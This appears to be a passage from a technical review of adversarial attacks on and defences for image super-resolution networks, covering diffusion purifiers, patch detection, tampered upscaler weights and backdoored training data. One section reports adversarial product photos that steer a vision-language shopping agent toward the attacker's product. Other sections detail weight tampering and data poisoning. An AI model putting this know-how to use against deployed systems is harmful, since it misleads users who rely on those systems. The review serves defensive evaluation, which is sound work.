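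At t′ = 90, super-resolution was barely better than wavelet denoising as a first step. Accuracy under attack was 68.6% with wavelets, 68.7% with EDSR, 68.8% with ESRGAN and 69.5% with MDSR. Two other denoisers did worse. Non-local means, which averages similar parts of the image, reached 62.7%, and total variance minimisation reached 57.0%. Accuracy on clean images was also higher with super-resolution, up to 73.3% with MDSR against 71.2% with wavelets. The comparison doesn't include diffusion alone, so it doesn't show whether any of these steps still helps at that noise level.

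With ESRGAN, accuracy under attack fell slightly as the scale factor increased, from 68.8% at a factor of 2 to 67.3% at 4 and 66.8% at 8. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a diffusion-based upscaler had no advantage over MDSR. It reached 86.3% at a factor of 4, compared with 86.9% for MDSR at a factor of 2, and lost 3 points of clean accuracy.

### Results when the attacker knows it

The next table gives accuracy under attacks that take the purifier into account. ScoreOpt is a faster purifier that estimates the clean image in a single denoising step and refines the estimate a few times. The budget was 4/255 for AutoAttack on ImageNet and 8/255 for AutoAttack, BPDA and PGD on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't give a budget for DiffAttack.

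| Attack | Images and classifier | Purifier | Without super-resolution | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DiffPure | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| DiffAttack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DiffPure | 28.1 | 43.8 |
| AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 71.3 | 86.9 |
| DiffAttack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 45.3 | 59.5 |
| BPDA with EOT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | DiffPure | 81.4 | 83.0 |
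| BPDA with EOT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ScoreOpt | 88.1 | 91.0 |
| PGD with EOT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ScoreOpt | 59.4 | 60.8 |

The last two rows use the same system and budget, but accuracy is 91.0% under BPDA and 60.8% under the other attack. An attacker can choose the stronger method, so the system's robust accuracy is at most about 61%. The 91.0% figure is high mainly because BPDA's stand-in is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier.

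Super-resolution adds only 1.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD with EOT. Park and colleagues tested 512 images, so the difference is about 7 images, well within the 4-point margin of error. Adversarial training, which teaches the classifier itself to resist attacks, reached 66.0% under the same attack. On clean images, however, that classifier scored 87.5%, compared with 94.1% for PuriFlow. It would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 56% of images were attacked. A defender worried about deliberate, repeated attacks would still have reason to prefer it.

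The large gains in the table all come from the DiffPure version, for which the paper reports no result under PGD with EOT. Dai and colleagues report that DiffPure alone scores 71.0% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD with EOT, on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. The increase from 40.9% to 52.9% on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of a 12-point gain against the best available attack. The noise levels also differed, with t′ = 150 for DiffPure and 130 for PuriFlow.

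How the attacks computed their gradients matters here, but the supplement only partly explains it. According to the supplement, the white-box attacks ran on the entire PuriFlow pipeline. BPDA used 50 steps with 15 random draws each, and PGD used 200 steps with 20 draws each. The supplement doesn't specify whether the attacks used the exact gradient of the super-resolution network or that of a stand-in. Each attack step took slightly longer with ESRGAN than with MDSR, which suggests that the upscaler was at least running during the attack. A stand-in would have been unnecessary, since both networks are differentiable. Anyone repeating the test should use the upscaler's exact gradient and start with the DiffPure version.

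The supplement also reports a result that doesn't depend on any particular attack. In randomised smoothing, a system classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change the outcome. Adding super-resolution raised the share of ImageNet images that a large classifier, BEiT-L, labelled correctly with this guarantee from 54.3% to 59.7% at size 1, and from 13.1% to 21.3% at size 3. A perturbation of size 3 spread evenly over an image changes each pixel by only about 2 levels.

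This guarantee covers changes to the image that the noise is added to. In the text, Park and colleagues describe adding noise to the input, but their algorithm adds it after the upscaler. If they ran the algorithm as written, the guarantee covers changes to the upscaler's output rather than to the input, which is what an attacker controls. The upscaler could amplify a small change to the input.

### Blurring first, then rebuilding with ResShift

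Dai and colleagues remove fine detail and use a super-resolution network to replace it. For ImageNet, they replace each pixel with the average of the other 14 pixels in the 3 × 5 block around it. ResShift then restores the picture in 15 steps. Finally, they resize the result for the classifier.

They chose a diffusion upscaler because ordinary upscalers can carry a perturbation through to the output. They argue that a diffusion upscaler is better isolated from the perturbation because it generates the picture from random noise and uses the small image only as a condition.

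That describes SR3 better than ResShift, whose starting point still contains the small image. The paper's own measurements also give the argument little support. The table shows accuracy with ResNet-50 on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Processing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rounding to whole pixel values | 38.3 |
| ResShift only | 41.2 |
| Blur only | 55.9 |
| Blur, then ResShift | 67.6 |
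| Blur, then SR3 | 67.2 |
| Blur, then DiffPure | 65.3 |

On its own, ResShift is only 3 points better than rounding, so it must let most of the perturbation's effect through. SR3 starts from pure noise, but this does not improve its results. The blur removes most of the perturbation, and the three diffusion methods then recover about the same amount. ResShift's advantage is speed. It takes 1.1 seconds per image, against 25.1 for SR3, and a 4-step version takes 0.4 seconds and still reaches 65.3%.

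The pipeline keeps 75.3% accuracy on clean images, which is high for a purifier, but Dai and colleagues describe the purified images as relatively low in quality and recommend using them mainly to detect attacks. They also tested attacks that generate a misleading picture from scratch with a diffusion model, so there is no added perturbation to remove. The pipeline's accuracy on ImageNet was 42.2% under one such attack, AdvDiff, compared with about 25% for the other purifiers.

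The results against attackers who know the defence are much less convincing. Under PGD with EOT at 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet was 66.9%, hardly lower than the 69.8% under ordinary PGD, but the attack computed gradients only through the diffusion part. The blur uses in-place operations that stop the gradient, which Dai and colleagues present as a strength of the defence.

If one program blocks the gradient calculation for the blur, an attacker can rewrite the blur in another. The blur is a weighted sum, so except at the image border, the gradient for each pixel is the average of the gradients at its 14 neighbours. The 66.9% accuracy was therefore measured against an attacker who leaves out the system's most effective step, and the accuracy under a complete attack remains unknown.

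### Patches

An adversarial patch changes a small area as strongly as the attacker likes, so a little noise won't hide it. SuperPure and DiffPAD instead use super-resolution to find the patch, because a network trained on natural images reproduces it badly.

SuperPure masks the pixels it finds, then enlarges and shrinks the image again. Khalili and colleagues tested it with patches computed against the classifier alone. A 64 × 64 patch, covering about 8% of an ImageNet picture, reduced ResNet-152's accuracy to 4.4%. Masking raised it to 66.2%, and the final enlarging and shrinking raised it to 70.6%, compared with 33.8% for PatchCleanser.

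SuperPure's final step enlarges the image by a factor of 2 and shrinks it back, as PuriFlow does, but without the diffusion. This step accounts for all of SuperPure's accuracy of nearly 60% against weak changes scattered over many small areas. Masking alone left accuracy at 0% because the differences were too small to exceed its threshold.

SuperPure also raised clean accuracy by about 8 points, which is surprising for a filter. But the undefended classifiers started unusually low. EfficientNet-B0, which normally reaches about 77% on ImageNet, scored 60.8%. The extra sharpening may have compensated for a fault in how the test images were prepared, so a defender shouldn't expect the same gain.

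Khalili and colleagues also attacked the complete system, with access to the upscaler and its gradients. With SuperPure, ResNet-152's accuracy was 60.4% for 48 × 48 patches and 51.5% for 64 × 64 patches, compared with 9.1% and 4.9% for plain shrinking and enlarging. Part of this advantage may be gradient masking. Whether a pixel exceeds the masking threshold is a yes-or-no decision, which gives the attacker no useful gradient, and Khalili and colleagues credit operations that "do not preserve gradients in a predictable way". They didn't report a defence-aware test with scattered patches.

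DiffPAD uses a diffusion model for both finding and repairing the patch. Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *DiffPAD*, describe these steps:

1. Shrink the image by bicubic interpolation and restore it with diffusion super-resolution.
2. Subtract the restored image from the input.
3. Count the pixels whose difference exceeds a threshold, to estimate the patch's area.
4. Slide a square of that area over the image and stop where it covers the most differing pixels.
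5. Mask the square and let the same diffusion model fill it in from the surroundings.

The threshold in step 3 increases linearly with the average squared difference over the whole image. Fu and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the restoration error grows in proportion to the patch's area. An upper bound alone isn't enough to infer the area from the error, so the evidence for the rule is their measurements with patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, which fall close to a line.

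When attackers did not account for the defence, DiffPAD restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Two patch attacks reduced the accuracy of the classifier ConvNeXt to 4.7% and 3.9%, and DiffPAD raised it to 82.3% and 82.2%, compared with 83.9% on clean images without a defence. DiffPure reached about 74%. Super-resolution helps mainly by locating the patch. When Fu and colleagues used the restored image directly, without locating the patch and filling it in, accuracy was only about 70%.

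Fu and colleagues also ran BPDA against DiffPAD on Inception-v3, where DiffPAD kept 90.0% and 88.3% accuracy under the two attacks. These figures are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who understands the method. BPDA computed gradients as if the defence returned its input unchanged, but DiffPAD cuts out the patch and paints over it, so the gradients contained no information about how to avoid detection. A better attack would make the patch easy for the upscaler to reproduce, or give it a shape that doesn't fit the search. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPAD assumes the patch fits in a square, which isn't true of something like adversarial glasses.

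### Images that software agents read

Most of these tests use photographs of about 224 × 224 pixels with one main object, whereas an AI agent that shops or answers questions looks at whole web pages and photographs full of text. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used diffusion purifiers to clean such images before passing them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes pictures and text. They didn't test super-resolution, but their results concern a problem shared by any purifier with a fixed image size.

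Existing purifiers usually resize their input to 256 × 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model was trained on. For a web page of 960 × 540 pixels, this discards seven eighths of the pixels and shrinks a letter 12 pixels wide to about 3. Enlarging the picture afterwards wouldn't restore the text, because the upscaler would have to guess the letters.

Resizing photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and purifying them with a method called Divide-and-Conquer lowered accuracy on questions about text in the photographs by 35.7 points, even without an attack. Lin and colleagues then cut the full-size images into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and purified each tile, which reduced the loss to 4.0 points. Part of this improvement came from taking a majority vote over 20 random purifications, compared with 8 for the resized version. Averaging the scores of only four purifications at full size lowered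 accuracy by 10.8 points, still far less than resizing did. On 1,000 further questions, with the original voting rules, accuracy fell by 41.5 points with resizing and 5.9 points with tiling.

In each attack, the agent had to pick one of five products on a shop page. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 levels per pixel, which is clearly visible, though people could still recognise the products. The attacker also designed the perturbations to survive the JPEG compression and resizing that websites apply. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

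With Divide-and-Conquer at full size, the agent was right 85.0% of the time against these attacks. JPEG compression and rounding to fewer pixel values, set to reduce clean accuracy no more than the purifier did, reached at most 40.0%. The attackers knew the agent's model but not the defence.

The next table adds attackers who computed their perturbations through the defence. The figures in the "unaware" column differ slightly from the 85.0% figure because they cover a wider set of precomputed attacks and the purifiers are random. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise where the model's attention is high, and its stronger version also adds more noise elsewhere.

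| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attacker unaware (%) | Attacker aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

Divide-and-Conquer loses 30 points of accuracy when the attacker knows about it, but it remains far ahead of JPEG compression. The stronger version loses only 8 points, but its clean accuracy is about 2 points lower. Removing the attention map didn't measurably change clean accuracy or accuracy against unaware attackers, so targeting the noise seems to matter little.

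Unlike many tests of purifiers, these attacks used the exact gradient through every denoising step. Lin and colleagues still treat the results as upper limits, and their checks support that caution. The main attack ran for 60 steps. Continuing to 180 steps on 20 pages, with a restart, lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the version with the same noise everywhere and by 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. Divide-and-Conquer started this check at 97.5%, so either those pages were not typical of the main test or the attack on them was weaker. In another check, on 10 pages, Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy didn't drop when the attack budget rose from 8 to 24 levels, and dropped clearly only at 128. With so few pages this may be chance, but an attack that doesn't succeed more often with a larger budget is also one sign of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues didn't report either check for the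 stronger version, so its 80.8% result most needs testing with a longer attack.

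## Attacks on the super-resolution network itself

An attacker can target the upscaler rather than a classifier, making a small change to the input image that spoils or alters the enlarged picture. An attacker who never sees the user's images can still publish a network with tampered weights and wait for someone to download it.

### Small changes to the input

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight published networks and bicubic interpolation at a scale factor of 4. If G is the upscaler, L the clean small image and L′ the attacked one, their attack maximises

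‖G(L′) − G(L)‖₂  subject to  ‖L′ − L‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker uses the network's own output for the clean image as the reference, so they don't need the sharp original. They then run the iterated gradient-sign attack for 50 steps of size ε/50, so a pixel changes by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every step.

For EDSR on Set5 with a budget of 8/255, the attacked input had a PSNR of 41.4 dB against the clean input, and its output had a PSNR of 17.1 dB against the network's output for the clean input. The second figure therefore leaves out the mistakes that EDSR makes on clean images. A PSNR of P decibels corresponds to a typical error of 255 / 10^(P/20) levels, so the network made the error about 16 times larger, from 2.2 levels in the input to 36 in the output. Choi and colleagues saw no obvious change in the attacked inputs, but patterns like fingerprints covered the enlarged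 pictures.

Bicubic interpolation stayed stable because its fixed weights limit how much a change in the input can alter the output, whereas a trained network has no such built-in limit. At factor 4, the absolute values of the four cubic weights add up to at most about 1.23 along a row or column. Changing every input pixel by up to 8 levels can therefore change an output pixel by at most 8 · 1.23², or about 12 levels, whatever the picture shows.

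The next table gives results for BSD100, the set of 100 photographs, at 8/255. RRDB is ESRGAN's generator trained only on pixel error, and CARN-M is a small network meant for mobile devices. The last column gives the result under the most harmful perturbation computed on any of the seven other networks.

| Network | Weights (million) | Output PSNR, own attack (dB) | Typical error (levels) | Output PSNR, worst transferred attack (dB) |
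|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 26.7 | 12 | 33.5 |
| EDSR-base | 1.5 | 19.2 | 28 | 26.1 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 16.1 | 40 | 24.1 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 15.9 | 41 | 23.7 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 14.6 | 48 | 22.2 |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 9.6 | 85 | 15.2 |

ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, so the 5 dB difference between them must come from training. Choi and colleagues explain that GAN-trained networks produce sharper texture and so amplify small perturbations into unwanted texture. Larger networks also tended to be more fragile, though RCAN was slightly more fragile than EDSR despite having about a third as many weights.

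An attacker who doesn't know which network the user runs does less damage. Perturbations computed on the small networks CARN and EDSR-base transferred best to other networks, and those computed on RCAN transferred worst. ESRGAN is a poor choice even against such an attacker, because the most harmful perturbation transferred to it did more damage than EDSR suffered from a perturbation computed on EDSR itself.

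Choi and colleagues also computed one universal perturbation for a set of images by maximising the average damage. It did slightly less damage than perturbations made for each image, but the one computed for RCAN on BSD100 also damaged images from another test set. In another test, they changed only the middle of each image and measured the damage outside it. The damage spread because convolutions mix neighbouring pixels, and for ESRGAN the untouched region fell below 30 dB in nearly every case.

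The targeted version of the attack pushes the output towards a picture the attacker has chosen. Using ESRGAN and a perturbation limit of 16/255, Choi and colleagues changed 87 on a score card to 89 in the enlarged image, and all 20 viewers read it as 89. They also tried to make a person's eyes look closed in a video frame enlarged by another network, and 10 of 20 viewers saw them as closed. These two examples show that an attacker can change what viewers see in an enlarged picture, but they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

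### Why realistic output requires a sensitive network

A theorem offers one reason why adversarially trained networks are so fragile. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

‖G(L₁) − G(L₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖L₁ − L₂‖

holds for all pairs of possible inputs. A large K means that somewhere a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. An output enlarged by 4 has 16 times as many pixels as its input, which adds a factor of 4 to the ratio of ℓ2 sizes, so the EDSR result on Set5 implies a K of at least about 65.

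The theorem covers deterministic upscalers, which always return the same output for the same input. It states that

K ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants. W is the Wasserstein distance between two collections of pairs: small images with the network's outputs, and small images with their real originals. W is small only if the outputs look real and also fit their inputs. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit.

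The two-pixel patches from the discussion of generative networks show why. Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) shrink to a single pixel of 0.5. Suppose a little sensor noise, unrelated to the patch, spreads this pixel over values from 0.45 to 0.55. A perfectly realistic upscaler should produce each patch half the time at every value in that range. An upscaler with a random input can do this, but a deterministic one can choose between the patches only by the value of the small pixel.

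The network could produce (0, 1) for inputs below 0.5 and (1, 0) for inputs above it. Its outputs would look perfectly real as a group, but comparing them with their inputs would show that darker pixels always gave the same patch. To avoid this, the network has to alternate between the two patches in narrow bands of input values. With ten bands, each 0.01 wide, a change of 0.01 moves the input into the next band and changes the output by √2, so K is at least 141. With a hundred bands over the same range, K is at least 1,414. A regression network that always outputs grey avoids the problem, but its output is blurred.

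The theorem can't be used to work out how sensitive a particular network is, because its constants are unknown and a single sensitive input is enough to make K large. It also doesn't explain why EDSR is fragile, since EDSR's blurry output would allow a much smaller K. Robust training can therefore make a regression network like EDSR much less sensitive, but a realistic deterministic network can become less sensitive only by losing some realism or consistency with its input.

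Ohayon and colleagues also measured the average sensitivity of 14 methods for 4× upscaling, using a single attack level. Across three kinds of image damage, methods with more realistic and consistent output tended to amplify perturbations more. The main plots leave out methods far from this trend, so they are better evidence of the best available compromises than of a rule for every network.

The output of an attacked realistic network can look normal. Ohayon and colleagues shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise and enlarged them by a factor of 16 with GFPGAN, an adversarially trained network for faces. They computed perturbations, with a budget of 16/255, to make a classifier label the enlarged faces as female. GFPGAN added features such as makeup and jewellery. A second classifier, not used in the attack, labelled 63.3% of the faces as female before the attack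 and 72.2% after it. For a regression network trained on the same data, the share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The two networks differ in structure as well as in training, so comparing ESRGAN with RRDB gives clearer evidence that adversarial training increases sensitivity.

This sensitivity also has a use. Ohayon and colleagues searched for tiny input changes that made GFPGAN's outputs differ as much as possible, and found faces with different hair and apparent gender that all fitted the same small image. A user can run the same search on an important picture to find details the network invented. Details that stay the same may still be wrong, because the network can produce the same error every time.

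### Arbitrary-scale networks

Applying the 2019 attack to a network that can enlarge a picture by any factor takes a lot of computation, because every step computes the whole enlarged picture. Huang and colleagues avoid this by dividing the picture into as many blocks as the small image has pixels and computing the colour at only four random points in each block. The amount of computation is then the same whatever scale factor the user later chooses. They also add a loss term that increases the difference between neighbouring points, which makes the perturbation carry over slightly better to other networks.

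A single perturbation of each small image damaged its enlargements at every factor tested. For LIIF, the original design of this kind, the PSNR between clean and attacked outputs on BSD100 was 17.9 dB at factor 2, 16.6 dB at 4 and 17.8 dB at 30. Even at a factor of 1.01, which adds only a pixel or so to each side, the PSNR was only 27.1 dB. A small factor gives little protection because every colour still passes through the network.

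Part of the attack's strength comes from its step size. Huang and colleagues use ε/t at step t, so the steps start large and shrink. With equal steps, as in the 2019 attack, the output at factor 30 stayed at 23.4 dB. Choi and colleagues' figures may therefore understate how much damage their budget allows.

CiaoSR, a newer network, fell to about 12 or 13 dB, but the attack on it was probably larger. The paper's formulas place pixel values between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 is only 4 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. The input errors were about 3 levels for LIIF, which fits this limit, but about 6 for CiaoSR, which exceeds it. The result therefore isn't good evidence that CiaoSR is more fragile than LIIF.

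In a survey of 60 people, 44% of answers about the small images were "can't decide", and the rest were almost evenly split between the clean and attacked versions. For the enlarged images, 84% of answers favoured the clean version. The attack also affected software that used the enlarged images, and the next table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Small image | Enlarged | Attacked, then enlarged |
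|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs | 42.5 | 43.4 | 26.4 |
| Detecting faces | 56.3 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
| Reading house numbers | 54.3 | 55.2 | 25.0 |

Upscaling improves text recognition by 0.9 points on clean images and worsens it by 16 points on attacked ones. If the text recognizer is as accurate on small attacked images as on small clean ones, which Huang and colleagues didn't report, upscaling stops being worthwhile once about 5% of images are attacked. The same calculation gives about 36% for faces. Before upscaling pictures from strangers for automatic processing, it makes sense to check whether the gain on clean pictures justifies the risk.

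### Attacks through the reference picture

Reference-based networks, which take texture from a second, sharp image, give the attacker another image to change. Dai and Jiang changed only the reference, using 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. A digital signature on the small image being upscaled would not reveal this attack, and users seldom look closely at the reference.

PSNR here compares the output with the sharp original, so a larger drop means a worse result. On CUFED5, PSNR fell by 3.6 dB for TTSR, 5.0 dB for MASA, 9.3 dB for SSMTF and 10.6 dB for DATSR. On another set of pictures, DATSR lost 12.0 dB. Random noise in the reference lowered PSNR by at most 0.2 dB, so the damage depends on a pattern computed for the network. The damage also grew with the size of that pattern. On CUFED5, DATSR lost 4.0 dB with a budget of 2/255 and 11.9 dB with 16/255.

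Dai and Jiang attribute the difference between networks to how they handle the reference. TTSR and MASA shrink it first, which removes some of the fine pattern, while DATSR and SSMTF use it at full resolution. Using the full-resolution reference gives the newer networks more detail but also exposes them to the attack. The attack was also more effective when the reference matched closely. DATSR lost 10.6 dB with the most similar references and 8.6 dB with the least similar ones, presumably because it borrows less from a picture that doesn't match.

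The attack had not reached its limit after 50 steps, since 100 steps raised DATSR's loss to 12.0 dB on CUFED5. However, Dai and Jiang describe transferring a perturbation from one network to another as a remaining challenge. As defenses, they suggest recompressing the reference as a JPEG, rounding its pixel values or rejecting suspicious matches, but they did not test these measures. Controlling where reference pictures come from is a simpler protection for users who can do so.

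### Diffusion upscalers

The evidence on diffusion upscalers is less direct. Dai and Jiang left them out because random denoising works differently from a fixed mapping. The theorem of Ohayon and colleagues also doesn't apply to diffusion upscalers that draw fresh noise for each picture, because the noise can select either (0, 1) or (1, 0). This removes one reason for fragility but doesn't prove that they are robust. The theorem would apply again to a one-step version with no random input, because it would be deterministic.

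Dai and colleagues expect a diffusion upscaler to pass on less of a perturbation than other networks. They tested it as part of a defence for a classifier, with perturbations aimed at the classifier, so their results don't show what happens when an attacker targets the upscaler. For that, the objective of Choi and colleagues needs an average over the starting noise n:

maximise the average of ‖G(L′, n) − G(L, n)‖₂ over many draws of n

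This attack applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to an output image instead of a label. It has to pass gradients through every denoising step, so it takes much less computation against one-step upscalers than against those with 15 or 50 steps. Measuring the damage also requires enlarging the clean image twice with different noise, because those two results will differ somewhat and only a change beyond that difference counts as damage.

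### Countermeasures and what they cost

Choi and colleagues tried two countermeasures on EDSR under an 8/255 attack. Shrinking the attacked image by one pixel and resizing it back before upscaling raised the output PSNR from 16.1 to 25.0 dB, which reduces the typical error from 40 levels to 14. Self-ensembling, which enlarges flipped and rotated copies and averages the results, raised the PSNR to 23.5 dB, a typical error of 17 levels. Neither needs training, but self-ensembling with eight copies takes eight times the computation.

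Resizing and self-ensembling probably work as defenses because the perturbation fits one exact pixel grid and orientation. Choi and colleagues do not describe attacks that include these steps, but an attacker could easily add them. Resizing is a weighted sum and self-ensembling averages outputs, so gradients pass through both.

Yue, Li and colleagues (2021) combine three defenses in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*. They convert the image and some of the network's internal features into frequencies and randomly delete some of the high ones. A small detector first checks whether the image has been attacked, and the network skips the deletion if the image seems clean. They also train the network on attacked images, with perturbations computed in two steps and limited to 6/255.

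The paper describes the highest frequencies as the most likely to carry the attack. But its printed formula keeps a high frequency with a probability equal to its relative height, so it would keep the highest ones most often. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check which version works.

The table shows what each part adds to CDC, a network for real camera pictures, at an upscaling factor of 4. PSNR here measures how close the output is to the sharp original, so the figures can't be compared with those of Choi and colleagues.

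| Version | Clean (dB) | 4/255 (dB) | 8/255 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC alone | 29.33 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| Fixed deletion | 28.27 | 24.28 | 21.80 |
| Random deletion | 28.56 | 25.81 | 23.97 |
| Training on attacked images | 29.27 | 23.78 | 22.13 |
| Random deletion and training | 28.45 | 27.67 | 26.73 |
| All three measures | 29.30 | 27.65 | 26.88 |

Together, the three defenses raise PSNR under the strongest attack by 7.9 dB and barely reduce it on clean pictures. The detector helps mainly on clean pictures, where deletion and training together lower PSNR by 0.9 dB and the detector restores it.

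The 26.88 dB probably overstates how well the defence works against an attacker who knows the method. The test attack took only 10 steps, and the paper doesn't describe averaging gradients over the random deletions, so noisy gradients may have weakened it. The detector is another weak point because it makes a yes-or-no decision, and an attacker who gets an image past it also avoids the deletion. Yue and colleagues did not attack the detector during training. The most dependable gain is the 3.2 dB from training on attacked images alone, because that version has no random step or detector to interfere with an attack.

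Later work on robust training has been more modest. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LIIF on 8,000 clean and 100 attacked images. Its PSNR on clean images rose by at most about 0.01 dB, and a sensitivity index fell from 0.165 to 0.123. Fine-tuning on the clean images alone left the index almost unchanged. Choi and colleagues adapted this index from work on classifiers. It is the largest gradient found among random small changes to an image. It tracked attack results well in their tests, but it can't replace a new attack on the fine-tuned network.

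### Tampered weights

The attacks above require access to a picture before the user enlarges it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, published in February 2026, describes AdvSR, an attack that needs no such access. The attacker takes a published upscaler, trains it further and offers the result for download. The upscaler itself then adds the perturbation, but only to the kind of object the attacker chose.

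In the experiment, the attacker wanted a classifier to mistake war planes for trailer trucks. The training loss was

loss = −log p(c′ | G(L)) + λ · (difference between G(L) and the original)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to label c′ for the enlarged image. For war planes, c′ is "trailer truck". For every other picture it is the true label, which keeps the rest of the classifier's results normal. The second term keeps the enlarged picture close to the original, and λ sets its weight. The attacker needs a copy of the classifier to compute this loss.

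At an upscaling factor of 2, the tampered SwinIR caused a five-class classifier to mislabel 80% of war planes, compared with 4% for a clean version. Its PSNR was 27.59 dB, slightly higher than the clean version's 27.34 dB, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 98%. The error rate for war planes was 82% with a tampered SRCNN and 68% with a tampered EDSR, both with somewhat lower image quality. The test used 50 war planes, so these rates have a margin of error of 11 to 13 points.

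With 20 classes, the tampered SwinIR caused 60% of war plane images to be misclassified, but only 26% were assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The tampering also visibly damaged the images, lowering PSNR from 26.05 to 20.57 dB and SSIM from 0.84 to 0.48.

A classifier with more classes can still be vulnerable. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025), mostly the same researchers, used the same method against a classifier with 43 classes in *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report. The classifier correctly labelled 82% of war planes in the sharp originals but only 36% in the tampered SwinIR's output, where it labelled another 28% as trailer trucks. The changes to the images were subtle, though visible on close inspection. An earlier stage of the same training run lowered accuracy to 10%, but with obvious colour distortion.

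The different settings may explain why the 20-class attack looked so much worse. Reid and colleagues chose λ so that the two terms of the loss started about equal. In the 20-class test, the image-quality term started at about one eightieth of the other term. An attacker who spent longer tuning the settings would probably find a better balance than either study did.

Reid and colleagues also describe three failed attempts that show why this attack is difficult. They first added Carlini–Wagner perturbations to the sharp training pictures, but these differ from picture to picture, and the upscaler never learned when to produce which. A universal perturbation was easy to learn, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy across all classes from 90% to 62%, which any user would notice. Training the upscaler only to suppress the label "war plane" ruined classification of the other classes too. The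 attack stayed confined to one class only when the loss also rewarded correct labels for everything else.

AdvSR has so far been tested on only one family of classifiers and one pair of classes. The 2026 paper doesn't test whether the effect transfers to a classifier that the attacker hasn't seen, or whether it persists after further training on clean images.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

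A backdoored upscaler works normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a certain small pattern, in which case it produces a picture the attacker has chosen. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding the trigger to some low-resolution training images and replacing their high-resolution counterparts with the chosen picture. Unlike AdvSR, the attack also requires someone to add the trigger to an input image after training.

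*I2I Backdoor* (2024) studies backdoor attacks on upscalers and denoisers. It compares its own trigger with simpler ones: a 16 × 16 patch in the corner of a 128 × 128 image, a fixed noise pattern, a slight colour shift, and faint copies or reflections of another picture. *BadRefSR* (2025) puts the trigger in the reference picture instead, for example as a small white square, a photo filter or a slight warping of the whole image.

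Poisoned training pairs of this kind are easy to spot, because the sharp picture obviously doesn't match the small one. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *BadSR*, remove this clue by changing the sharp picture only slightly. They look for a poisoned picture H′ that minimises

‖φ(H′) − φ(T)‖²  subject to  ‖H′ − H‖₂ ≤ a small limit

where H is the correct sharp picture, T the attacker's target and φ the features computed by a substitute network. To a person, H′ looks like H, but its features resemble those of T. The trigger is a faint perturbation computed on a substitute upscaler, and a search procedure picks the training pairs on which the backdoor will have the most influence. The attacker only has to publish the data set and never touches the training program or the finished weights.

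Guo and colleagues consider two defences that a user could apply to every input, compressing it and rounding it to fewer pixel values. Either defence might break up a faint noise pattern but is unlikely to remove a colour shift or a smooth warp, because compression is designed to preserve such broad features.

### Checking a downloaded model

A user should download weights from the original developers and compare the file's checksum with the one they publish. This rules out a copy altered by someone else, but not weights that were tampered with before release.

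The next step is to enlarge a standard test set and compare the results with the published PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. This would have exposed the tampered 20-class SwinIR, whose PSNR was more than 5 dB below that of its clean version, but not the five-class SwinIR, whose PSNR was higher than normal. Tampering with SRCNN showed more clearly in LPIPS, which rose from 0.15 to 0.26, than in PSNR, which fell by only 0.6 dB.

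If the enlarged pictures go to a classifier, accuracy has to be checked class by class. In the 43-class test, overall accuracy was 87.3% on the sharp originals and 84.6% on the output of the most aggressive tampered upscaler, a drop that a user might blame on ordinary upscaling errors. But accuracy on war planes fell from 82% to 10%. Even a few pictures per class are useful. If a tampered upscaler causes 26% of a class to receive one particular wrong label, ten pictures from that class will include at least one such error 95% of the time. Running the same pictures through plain interpolation and a second upscaler from another source helps distinguish tampering from classes that are simply hard to recognise.

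The system can also run the comparison with interpolation permanently, classifying each picture once after the upscaler and once after bicubic enlargement, and flagging those that receive different labels. This check suits AdvSR particularly well because an attacker who has only tampered with the upscaler's weights cannot influence the interpolated version. An attacker who can alter the input may still fool the classifier on both versions. The check doubles the classifier's work, and it also flags pictures whose labels differ because the upscaler has improved them.

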